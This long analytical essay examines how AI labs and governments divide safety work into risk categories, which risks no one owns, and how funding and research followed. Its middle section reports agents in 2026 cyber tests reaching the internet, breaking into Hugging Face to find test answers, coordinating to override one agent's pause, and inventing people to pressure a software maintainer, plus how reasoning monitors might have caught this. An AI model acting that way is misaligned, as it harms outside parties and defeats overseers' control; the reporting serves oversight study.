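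These later documents divide the work by the stage of a model's life, whereas the 2025 framework divided it mainly by subject. OpenAI has also let four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, work on site. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* assigns them alignment, safeguards and monitoring, none of which belongs to a single tracked category. If the finished framework is also divided by stage, OpenAI may have reorganised its leaders around the list of tracked categories just as that list was becoming less important.

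### Anthropic's groups and its scaling policy

Anthropic divides much of its safety work by task. Its Frontier Red Team tests models for dangerous abilities, its Safeguards group builds protections against misuse and looks for abuse, and its alignment researchers, whom Leike joined after leaving OpenAI, study misalignment. Anthropic has described the work of all three groups but has not said how many people or how much computing power each has.

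At Anthropic, testing came before the formal thresholds. In July 2023 the company described more than 150 hours of work with biosecurity experts, who had tried to get harmful information out of its models. It published its first Responsible Scaling Policy that September. People who were already studying biological misuse could therefore help write a policy in which it was a central concern. This fits the institutional view, though Anthropic had presumably started the tests because it thought the danger was real.

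The third version of the policy, published in February 2026, dropped Anthropic's promise to pause development unilaterally if it couldn't make a model safe enough. It also separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Crossing a threshold can still lead to safeguards and published reports, but it is less likely to stop development by itself.

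Two months later, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. According to the model's system card, the scaling policy had not required this. In 2025 the policy had no formal threshold for cyber capability. People who had seen what the model could do therefore made one of the most important release decisions of 2026 outside the company's system of thresholds. This is strong evidence for the view that priorities follow the risks. It also shows the drawback of relying on judgement, because nobody outside Anthropic could have predicted the decision from its published rules, or complained that the company had broken them if it had released the model.

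### Google DeepMind's domains

*AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, August 2024) describes how the company organised its safety work. The AGI Safety and Alignment team had one part for alignment research and another, Frontier Safety, for dangerous-capability tests and the company's Frontier Safety Framework. A separate team in the same organisation handled safety training for the then-current Gemini models. There is no equally detailed public account of how these teams are organised in late 2026.

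The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, in May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. By September 2025 it covered CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, machine learning research and misalignment. Google DeepMind added manipulation five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion.

Google DeepMind already had staff who could test for manipulation. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024) tried out tests of persuasion and deception on Gemini models two months before the company published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework. That version left out persuasion, and the company added manipulation as a domain only after the EU's code of practice had named it as a systemic risk in July 2025. Having these researchers probably made the category easier to add, and the law may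 have made adding it urgent.

### A category that changed a model

At Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, a risk category affected what a model learned. TNW's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training. Its score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal cost

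(90.5 − 81) ÷ (90.5 − 33) ≈ 17%

of the improvement that the new model would otherwise have made. Most of the gain remained, probably because a model that becomes good at programming in general also becomes better at finding mistakes in other people's programs.

Moonshot had a practical reason to work on the training data. It published the model's weights in November, and a developer can't monitor people who run a downloaded model on their own computers. Those people can switch off refusals more easily than they can restore knowledge the model never learned, although someone with enough data and skill could train it back in. The cyber category clearly changed the product, but it probably didn't make it much safer, since 81% is still a very high score.

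No public record shows which of Moonshot's staff chose the material to remove, or whether they considered doing the same for biology.

### Specialist and integrated teams

Chen argues for merging safety with research because safety staff can then influence a model while people are still building it. If they see it only shortly before launch, it is too late to change the training data, and every objection means a delay. TNW adds that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings that nobody acts on.

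Critics of the merger reply that safety staff who report to the head of research have less power to stop a product that the head of research wants to finish. They also worry that nobody will assess how risks combine when each subject has its own leader. Suppose a model is slightly below the High threshold in both biology and cyber. The biology leader thinks a novice would still fail because DNA suppliers screen their orders. The cyber leader thinks the risk is low because the model can break into only poorly defended companies. If one of those companies is a DNA supplier, the model could be dangerous even if both leaders are right about their own subjects.

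To address risks that combine categories, OpenAI has the Safety Advisory Group, which is supposed to consider all the categories together, and Jain, to whom all three leaders report. The success of this arrangement depends on whether anyone looks for such combinations, but the tests mostly measure one subject at a time.

Neither design has a clearly better record. Superalignment was a specialist team with its own leaders, and it couldn't get the computing power it had been promised. The delay to Astra came after the merger, under the integrated design that critics expected to be weaker. But OpenAI hasn't said who decided on the delay, and before 2026 the older Preparedness team never had a Critical model to stop. It's quite possible that the same people would have reached the same conclusion under either design.

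Several people who left blamed something other than how the safety teams were organised. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI, and about the growing influence of the company's communications and lobbying staff. In February 2026 researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned within days of each other, and ABC15's *AI safety shake-up* linked their departures to concern about commercial pressure. The two companies organise safety differently, so team structure was probably not the main cause.

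David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October 2026, is the most informative critic. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 adds in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) that he had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework. He blamed the company's culture of rushing from launch to launch, though his role gave him reason to defend the risk categories or propose better ones. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that finding problems by trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems do. He wanted a level of care closer to that taken at nuclear power plants.

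OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures, and the pause in training that summer partly supports this. Some people online criticized Robinson and suggested that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how much of its stock they own. The request is reasonable, but owning stock wouldn't make his description of the company wrong.

If he is right, risk categories had less influence over safety work than the frameworks suggest. They determined what OpenAI tested, which results could hold up a launch and, by 2026, how it divided the work between leaders. They had much less effect on whether a team got its computing power or kept its leader, which the company's interests and internal politics explain better. Anthropic's decision on Mythos fits the risk-driven view better than either of the other two views.

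The best way to check this would be to examine records of computing power by team, starting with what Superalignment requested and received. The Safety Advisory Group's papers from August 2026 would show who first proposed delaying Astra. If the cyber leader proposed the delay on the basis of the threshold, the category mattered a great deal. If senior researchers decided on the delay because they were alarmed by what they had seen, and then used the threshold to explain their decision, Astra's case would be much more like that of Mythos.

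## Risks that no institution or team owns

However a company or government divides up its safety work, some dangers will fall outside every team's job. An orphaned risk is a danger that people have recognised but that no institution or team has both the duty and the means to address.

Suppose the stair rail in a block of flats is coming loose, and all the residents know. It could stay loose for any of four reasons:

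- *No owner*: the lease doesn't mention the stairs, so repairing the rail is nobody's job.
- *Two owners who rely on each other*: the landlord expects the managing agent to fix it, and the agent expects the landlord to.
- *An owner without authority*: the caretaker is responsible for safety but can't spend money or close the stairs.
- *An owner without a method*: the caretaker has the money and the authority but can't tell which rails are about to fail.

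Each of these causes needs a different remedy. For example, a better way of inspecting rails would not help a caretaker who isn't allowed to spend money. Real cases often involve more than one cause.

### Two cyber tests in July 2026

OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test models' hacking skills largely to find out how much the models could help an attacker. In July 2026, models in both organisations' tests attacked outsiders without being asked to.

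OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet during training, when agents were supposed to work separately and offline. On 5 July the company began dealing with a failure that agents had caused in an internal service, but the leaders handling it didn't know about the messages or their significance. Cyber evaluations then resumed. Over the next week, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for answers to test questions. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

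OpenAI already monitored models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour during many training runs, but not during these evaluations. The company later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

The team that saw the signs in May came closest to owning the risk without having authority over it. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a run. The new rules suggest that responsibility had been unclear, but they don't show that the team tried to stop anything.

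The purpose of the test may also have hidden the danger. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from that group. Someone measuring misuse would see an impossible task as a wasted question, because the model scores zero, and could overlook the misalignment risk that a persistent model may start looking for the answer in places it shouldn't.

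According to AISI's *Incident Report* on the British test, staff ran cyber challenges 122 times with seven models. They deliberately allowed internet access, so no model had to escape, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

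One run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for two of the actions. The other nine runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI had tested 43 times, so Mythos 5 misbehaved in

9 ÷ 43 ≈ 21%

of its runs. That is a poor guide to how it would behave elsewhere, partly because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

In this case, the risk had two owners, AISI and the models' developers, and each relied on the other. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because this seemed unnecessary with models that developers had trained to behave well. The developers had let AISI switch off their filters because they trusted it to test safely. AISI also admits that it accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider.

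Anthropic may have had a similar problem with its own tests. It found four incidents in evaluations built by a single outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given Claude access to the real internet. Anthropic and the partner may each have assumed that the other had checked the connection, but this is only a guess.

The British case fits poorly with the view that framing sets priorities. AISI already studied loss of control as well as misuse, so its list of risks was broad enough. If a risk category misled anyone, it affected only the design of one test, which staff had set up to measure what a human attacker could achieve.

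### The EU's research exemption

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development on a model before its developer puts it on the market or into service. If this exemption covers the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, the European Commission's AI Office is responsible for addressing loss of control but has no authority over the laboratories where it happened.

The EU AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model is placed on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the Act applies when a supposedly contained test reaches real systems. The Commission said that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green politician who helped negotiate the Act, thought this didn't give companies enough legal certainty. Risto Uuk of the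 Future of Life Institute argued that the Act must apply once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that the Act has a separate exemption for models that developers build and use solely for scientific research. On his narrow reading, it might exempt a small model built to study how deception arises, but not a general-purpose model that also goes into products. He thinks the exemption for testing is more useful to developers, because it arguably covers whatever they do before they start using a model internally.

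To distinguish science from product development, Pistillo looks at the EU's chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. He concedes that scale may be a poor guide for AI, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous but is used for pure science. The requirement of controlled conditions seems more useful. A developer whose test led to a break-in at another company can hardly claim that the conditions were controlled, even if it sincerely believed they were.

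The answer could also differ between models in the same incident. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage at Hugging Face, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, copied some private test data into a public dataset. Pistillo notes that developers of models covered by the Act must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout development, including before release. The Commission may therefore have a stronger case over Sol, even though Sol did less of the damage.

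The AI Office has started to test its authority. It found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and demanded more information, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research.

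Even with clear authority, the office would have limited means. The Next Web reported in July that the unit with the new enforcement powers had 36 people. By September, the Commission had sent questions to more than 30 companies. The office's power to withdraw a model from the market also has no effect on a model that was never on sale.

California's law expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from models they use internally, so there is less doubt about whether it applies before release. But its reporting duty didn't cover the break-in at Hugging Face, which injured nobody.

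### Emotional dependence on chatbots

Suppose a widower talks to a chatbot for six hours a day and gradually stops seeing his friends. Nobody has attacked him, the chatbot works as its developer intended, and he would recommend it. A security agency has no reason to get involved, and a regulator looking for a defective product may not find one.

His case also falls outside most rules on frontier models. California's law covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure many people or cause enormous financial losses. OpenAI tracks only dangers whose harm is immediate or cannot be put right, while dependence builds slowly and may be reversible. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) lists psychological harm to vulnerable users among the cases for which developers' policies have no explicit trigger or planned response.

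Of the three main public AI bodies, only the European Commission's AI Office can compel developers to address users' dependence on chatbots, using its powers under the AI Act. The Commission expects providers of the most advanced models to address harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). This could cover a chatbot that pleads with a widower whenever he tries to log off, but probably not one that is simply patient and always available, even though he might end up just as isolated. The Act also requires companies to tell users they are talking to a machine, but this doesn't help him because he already knows.

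AISI studies how AI influences people but can't order a company to change its product. The American testing centre's mandate is mainly about security. Consumer and data protection authorities may be able to act against a particular app under their general powers, but they would probably have to treat the harm as, for example, misleading advertising or misuse of personal data.

The UK body responsible for the risk of dependence on AI has no authority over it. In the EU, the main problem is the lack of a method for assessing manipulation, because OpenAI's first framework under the EU rules sets no capability levels for it.

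### Bias in the UK after 2025

When British ministers excluded bias from AISI's work in 2025, they pointed to a funding competition for fairer AI and to the technology department's work on AI assurance. Regulators also remained responsible for AI in their own sectors.

None of these is a full replacement. The competition can fund a fairer hiring tool, but it can't make an employer use one. Assurance mainly helps organisations that want their systems checked. Regulators can investigate unwilling companies, but the 2023 white paper gave them no new duty to do so.

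Suppose 300 employers use recruitment tools built on the same frontier model, which slightly underrates applicants with foreign names. A regulator with a mandate to address bias will usually see only the finished tool. If it receives one complaint, it will learn about one employer and perhaps a few dozen decisions. AISI has access to the model and could test it for the pattern before release, but ministers have told it not to focus on bias.

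Whether British regulators can fill this gap depends mainly on having staff who know how to test AI systems and have time to do it alongside their other work. The best way to check the ministers' claim would be to compare how many such staff each regulator had, and how many systems they examined, before and after February 2025. If both figures rose, other bodies took on more of the work. If neither did, ministers removed bias from one institution's remit without adding capacity elsewhere.

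### Harm among many agents

Agents influenced each other in the tests at both OpenAI and AISI, and nobody could have predicted this by testing one agent at a time. OpenAI's agents divided the work and shared discoveries. One recognised that an action against Hugging Face was unauthorised and paused, but continued after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Some other agents refused to take part.

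A simple example shows why communication matters. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a one in 1,000 chance of finding a dangerous shortcut. If they work separately, on average only one will find it. If they share everything they find, the chance that all 1,000 end up with the shortcut is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

A test of a single agent would still have a 99.9% chance of missing the problem.

OpenAI has taken responsibility for its own agents and is training them to distrust unauthorised instructions from others. Responsibility is much less clear when agents from several companies interact, for example while negotiating prices for different customers. Each developer can test its own model but may know little about the other models or the instructions that customers give them. There is also no obvious way to test for the risk, because a realistic test would need many companies' agents at once.

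### What developers' frameworks leave out

Fewer risks might go unowned if developers regularly looked for dangers outside their existing categories, but their published frameworks contain little commitment to doing so. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion on a scale from 0%, for a practice the framework didn't mention, to 100%. They gave more weight to the criteria they thought most important, then averaged the results across four areas. The table shows the overall scores and two of those areas.

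| Developer | Overall | Identifying risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 24% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 22% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 17% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 7% |

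All 12 developers scored between 0% and 10% on finding entirely new kinds of risk before release. Eight scored 25% or less on saying who owned each risk, while Microsoft scored 75% because it gives designated senior executives authority over risk decisions.

Some of these gaps would be fairly easy to close. A developer that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51% overall. Meta scored 50% for its exercises and workshops to look for new dangers after release, and 75% for its plans to add any dangers it found to its risk assessments.

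The scores measure what companies promise in one kind of document, and what they do in practice may be better or worse. For instance, Anthropic described open-ended testing in 2022 but got no credit because its framework didn't include it. Anthropic has since replaced the policy the researchers scored. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, so G42's result deserves some caution.

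### Why nobody prepares for the gaps

Mengesha argues that developers' policies concentrate on preventing failures within each hazard category and neglect what happens when prevention fails. In one of his examples, a cyberattack disrupts the safety procedures of a biological laboratory. A cyber team and a biology team could each have a good plan and still not know which should act first.

He blames incentives for much of this. Suppose a developer could spend $10 million on joint emergency drills and prevent $30 million of expected damage, of which only $3 million would fall on the developer. The drills would leave society $20 million better off, but the developer would lose $7 million. Companies also have reasons to keep their plans vague, because a published rule limits what managers can do when a competitor is ahead.

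Mengesha proposes a public register in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state in advance what they would do in each scenario published by an authority. Comparing the answers would show where two organisations each expected the other to act. The register might also speed up warnings. In July, Hugging Face disclosed its break-in four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were involved.

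A register can cover only scenarios somebody thought to include, so it would help more with known risks that nobody owns than with unknown ones. Mengesha also doesn't measure how much damage poor coordination causes or how much a register would prevent.

### Hard to measure, less severe or unowned

These risks may get little attention because they are hard to measure, or because they do less harm than a pandemic would, rather than because no one owns them. Cohere, a Canadian developer, says it leaves out autonomous AI and nuclear and radiological weapons because their risks are hard to measure. Stelling and colleagues quote its view that studies of these dangers are "limited in their methodological maturity". As for harm, the tests that went wrong in July apparently injured no one.

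These explanations lead to different predictions. If some risks are neglected because they are hard to measure, attention should increase soon after researchers develop a good test. If they are neglected because they are less severe, they should cause less expected harm than the risks with dedicated teams. If they are neglected because nobody is responsible for them, attention should increase once somebody is, even if the tests and the danger stay the same.

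Difficulty of measurement doesn't explain what happened at OpenAI, where effective monitors already existed. It doesn't explain the treatment of bias in the UK either, because comparing how often a tool rejects two groups is much simpler than running a biology trial. Researchers could also measure dependence by giving volunteers different versions of a chatbot and following their social lives for six months. Difficulty of measurement is a more convincing explanation for harm that arises among agents from many companies. Ziosi and colleagues separate problems that lack scientific consensus from those where people agree on what to do but haven't done it. An institution can fairly blame poor methods only for the first kind.

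Severity better explains some of the neglect, but it depends on how harm is counted. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 of a billion chatbot users became seriously isolated. None of those 100,000 people would count towards a threshold based on deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. The harm in AISI's test was small partly by luck, since the institute says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse result.

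OpenAI extended its monitoring after July, and AISI began building systems to watch its tests as they run. This fits the ownership explanation, because both organisations made somebody responsible for the danger. But the incidents had also shown that the danger was serious, so it's unclear whether ownership or severity led to these changes.

These cases support the view that institutions set priorities, because the same danger could get attention or be missed depending on who had the duty, access and authority. Framing may also have mattered within the tests, and the documents staff used to approve the July evaluations would help show how much. If staff considered only what a human attacker could do with the models, the misuse category probably kept them from seeing the danger. If someone warned about the models' own behaviour and managers went ahead to save time, deadlines mattered more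 than the category.

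## Whether funding and research attention followed the categories

A grant can get researchers to work on a risk that no one has taken responsibility for. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* offers money to study harm that arises when many AI agents interact, because the foundation expects some of these problems to "fall through the gaps".

If risk categories shape funding and research, the best-established categories should get most of the money and attention, and grants and papers should change soon after a category changes.

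### Government budgets

In 2023, the British government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute. The institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and that October the technology department set out the institute's budget for the rest of the decade (DSIT, 2025). The institute had £66 million for 2025/26 and would get £60 million in each of the next four years, enough to "maintain current operations", so the change of name brought no increase in funding.

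More money came a year later. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists these items on the risks of AI:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Biosecurity: a new laboratory, disease surveillance and medical countermeasures | £165 million |
| Cyber defence: AI agents that protect networks, and a centre that looks for vulnerabilities | £130 million |
| The AI Security Institute | £120 million |
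| Research on how AI will change jobs | £10 million a year |

The full package, which also supported British AI companies and chip design, came to more than £600 million (Stan, 2026, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*). If the institute spends its £120 million over the same four years, its average annual budget will rise from £60 million to £90 million.

Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the announcement to that summer's security incidents. The timing supports the view that risk drove the funding, because the institute's name hadn't changed for 20 months while the evidence of danger had grown a great deal.

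The way ministers divided the money fits that view less well. The incidents involved hacking, yet biology got £35 million more than cyber defence. Ministers may have thought a pandemic would be worse. Biology may also have been cheaper for the government to support, because OpenAI and Anthropic offered the new laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. And £65 million of the biosecurity money is for surveillance and countermeasures, which would also help against a natural outbreak. A health official could have asked for much the same without mentioning AI, so the AI category probably attracted less than the full £165 million.

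The American testing centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, ABC News reported in November 2026. The comparison evidently counts only £60 million of British funding, worth about $80 million that autumn, and leaves out the extra £120 million. Congress had allowed the original US institute up to $10 million in 2024, and the sum has stayed the same despite two changes of name and rapid growth in models' hacking ability. That growth without a larger budget weakens the view that risk drives funding. Politics in Washington seems a better explanation.

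### Philanthropic spending

Coefficient Giving, which as Open Philanthropy had paid for staff placements in Washington, is giving far more than any government testing body spends. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* contains these figures:

| Area | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and security, including training and recruiting people for the field | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
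| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by late summer |

Coefficient Giving slightly more than doubled its funding for both AI and biosecurity between 2024 and 2025, and AI got about five and a half times as much as biosecurity in each year. The foundation's total giving rose by over 50% in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, so funding for both areas grew faster than total giving.

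The foundation gives two main reasons for the increase. Its head of AI and biosecurity grants now expects transformative AI sooner, largely because models have improved so quickly, and the foundation wants grantees to be ready for a possible wave of new donors. The second reason has little to do with how anyone describes AI. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, also cites it to explain a large rise in giving to global health, including malaria. That giving will total $4.5 billion over three years. Part of the increase for AI would therefore probably have happened whatever risk categories people used.

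Much of the new money may come from the AI industry itself. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, links the next wave of donations to AI companies' stock market listings. If that is right, funding for research on the dangers of AI will depend partly on how investors value AI companies.

A smaller donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, divided its money even more unevenly. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that 86% of the fund's $34 million went to AI and 7% to biosecurity. The post sorted 89 organisations into one or two areas each, based on their websites. This method is good enough to show that AI received by far the most money, but "AI" could mean anything from mathematics to lobbying. Coefficient Giving's totals have the same weakness, because they don't separate misuse from misalignment.

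The AI Safety Fund gives a closer view of how categories affect grants. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up with several philanthropies in October 2023, and its size is over $10 million, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. In late 2024 the fund invited proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content, such as deepfakes. In *AISF Biosecurity RFP*, the fund asked for research on AI systems "operating in biological contexts", and in *AISF Cybersecurity RFP* it used the same sentence with "cybersecurity contexts".

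In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* listed 11 grantees, who shared more than $5 million. Judging by the project titles and the organisations, about four projects are on biology, three on cybersecurity, and three on the oversight or behaviour of agents, while one tests language models more generally. None is obviously about synthetic content, although the fund had asked for proposals on it.

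The categories determined what people could apply for, but one of the four, synthetic content, apparently led to no grants. The fund received more than 100 proposals, and counting them by subject would show whether few researchers applied to study synthetic content or reviewers turned them down. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of the framing from that of the companies' interests, because the companies that paid into the fund had helped make biology and cyber standard categories.

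### Counts of research papers

Four recent studies counted papers on AI safety and got different totals. The largest, *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), covers 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Silva used a language model to sort the papers by title and abstract into safety, ethics, reliability and everything else, and then to check that safety or ethics was one of the main aims of each paper sorted into those two classes. Silva defined safety narrowly, much as developers' frameworks do, and put most work on the reliability of ordinary systems in a separate class.

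*Brainrot* (2026) uses a wider definition that includes harm to users' mental health. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares what companies and universities published on generative AI. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) covers only papers on safety or ethics and measures how many deal with both.

| Study | Papers covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
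| Silva | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of papers |
| *Brainrot* | Leading AI conferences, 2022 and 2025 | Safety rose from about 9% to about 12% |
| *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* | Generative AI papers, January 2020 to March 2025 | Safety and reliability made up 255 of 1,272 company papers (20%) and 438 of 3,140 academic papers (14%) |
| *Mind the Gap!* | 6,442 papers on safety or ethics | 44.6% safety only, 45.9% ethics only, 9.5% mixed |

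None of these studies covers all AI research, most of which appears outside the leading conferences.

Silva tested the sorting by having a model from a different developer repeat it on samples. The two models' agreement was 0.89 on which papers to keep in the first round but only 0.46 on whether safety or ethics was a main aim, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A person then labelled the 131 disputed cases and agreed with the original labels in 96. The exact totals are therefore uncertain, but errors of this size couldn't produce a rise from 34 safety papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025.

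Ethics papers also increased, from 318 to 1,213, and from 4.6% to 6.0% of the total, although their share fell at the general AI conferences. Research on present harms therefore grew alongside safety research, which counts against a simple version of the distraction argument, at least in research.

Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming, and training models to behave as intended made up 72% of the 2,182 safety papers. Eleven papers were mainly about evaluating dangerous capabilities, and one was mainly about biological risk. Silva's scheme has no heading for cyber, so a paper on AI-assisted hacking would have to go under another heading.

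By 2025 most large developers had set thresholds for biological misuse and philanthropists had given tens of millions of dollars for work on it, but the topic hardly appeared at these conferences. This is partly because the research is published elsewhere. RAND and OpenAI released their uplift studies as reports, and biologists have their own journals. The conferences also favour work that a researcher can do with a computer over long, expensive laboratory trials. According to Silva, 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements and about 1% studied people.

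Silva argues that developers' frameworks affect which tests people build and therefore which research they can fund and publish. The overall growth of safety research is consistent with this argument, but the topics studied mostly are not, because researchers wrote least about the dangers that the frameworks name.

The argument is stronger for harms that the frameworks leave out. Only eight of the safety papers mentioned race. Silva acknowledges that this is partly because the definitions put most work on social bias under ethics. Silva therefore also examined the vocabulary of all 254 papers that focused on race, whatever their class, and found that only three described the harm in terms of safety. Some of the others reported that filters meant to remove toxic language worked badly for speakers of African American English, and described this as bias even though a safety measure was causing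 the harm.

Emotional dependence on chatbots received even less research attention. According to *Brainrot*, only 10 of about 18,000 papers in 2025 dealt with threats to users' thinking and mental health, such as addiction and loss of skills.

Companies devoted a larger share of their generative AI papers to safety and reliability than universities did, but they concentrated on testing and alignment and published little about what happens after models are released. This fits the institutional view, because to sell their products companies need tested models that follow instructions, while research on harm to customers could embarrass them. Companies might still be doing that research privately.

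### What would show that framing had an effect

All these figures show where money and papers went. None of the studies shows that a risk category sent them there. To show that, a researcher would need three things:

- *timing*: the category changed before the grants or papers did
- *a comparison group*: similar grants or papers, whose category stayed the same, changed less
- *constant evidence*: nothing new about the danger came out in the meantime

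Suppose a funder changes its programme's name from "AI safety" to "AI security", and its yearly grants on misuse rise from 10 to 16. At a similar funder that kept the old name, they rise from 10 to 14. The estimated effect of the new name is

(16 − 10) − (14 − 10) = 2 grants

and the other four would have come anyway. The calculation works only if the two funders would have changed by the same amount without the new name.

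The timing of the growth in safety papers is weak evidence that research attention followed the risk categories. The share of safety papers had already tripled to 1.5% by 2023, and researchers had submitted those papers before the Bletchley summit. The largest jump, to 4.0%, came in 2024, after the summit but also after ChatGPT and its rivals had given thousands of researchers a new kind of system to study. Few grants from late 2023 could have led to papers so quickly.

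Growth in research may also lead funders to create a category, because officials who write calls for proposals often ask researchers what needs doing. A funder is much more likely to start a safety programme once 1,282 safety papers appear in a year, and someone who looked only at later years might conclude that the programme had created the field.

Good comparison groups are hard to find. African governments describe AI very differently. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) reviewed national strategies and 35 speeches and statements from 2023 to 2026. They found that development came first everywhere and that the risks mentioned were mostly near-term, such as disinformation, bias and lost jobs. Even if these governments' budgets followed the same pattern, that wouldn't show that framing shaped spending, because their countries also have less money and no frontier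 developers, and either could explain both the language and the spending. Iluobe and Selvan think scarcity only partly explains the language, and they didn't measure spending.

### British grants before and after February 2025

The renaming of the British institute comes closer to a fair test, because the institute opened one grant programme four months before the change and another less than three weeks after it. The government, the institute's chair and the maximum grant of £200,000 were the same for both.

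The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* opened the Systemic Safety Grants on 15 October 2024. It invited research on protecting society from "deepfakes, misinformation, and cyber-attacks" and on AI systems that fail unexpectedly. The first phase was worth £4 million of a planned £8.5 million.

On 5 March 2025 the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* announced a £5 million programme that reflected the institute's "renewed security focus". It emphasised misuse, critical infrastructure and human oversight, and did not mention deepfakes or misinformation. Nothing had happened in the previous five months to suggest that deepfakes were less dangerous, so the wording seems to have followed the institute's new name.

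The institute had been renamed the AI Security Institute by the time it announced the earlier programme's 20 grant winners in *Strengthening AI resilience*. It had chosen them itself from 82 applications that outside reviewers had shortlisted. The winners included projects on misinformation during emergencies, AI training for union members, and the privacy of people near someone wearing a smart device. Ministers' new emphasis on security evidently didn't keep these subjects out, although the institute may have felt bound by the call it had already published.

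Neither the October announcement nor the institute's summary of the winning projects mentions bias. If the institute was already not funding work on bias, ministers changed little about its grants when they excluded the subject in February 2025.

The Challenge Fund was also broader than its publicity. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches challenge fund* lists its four priorities as safeguards against misuse, control of AI systems, alignment with human intentions, and the resilience of infrastructure. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page, the institute would also consider other topics. There seems to be no public list of the winners, so only the wording of the two calls can be compared. That wording may have changed just because the institute had already funded research on society and had good reason to spend its next grants on something else.

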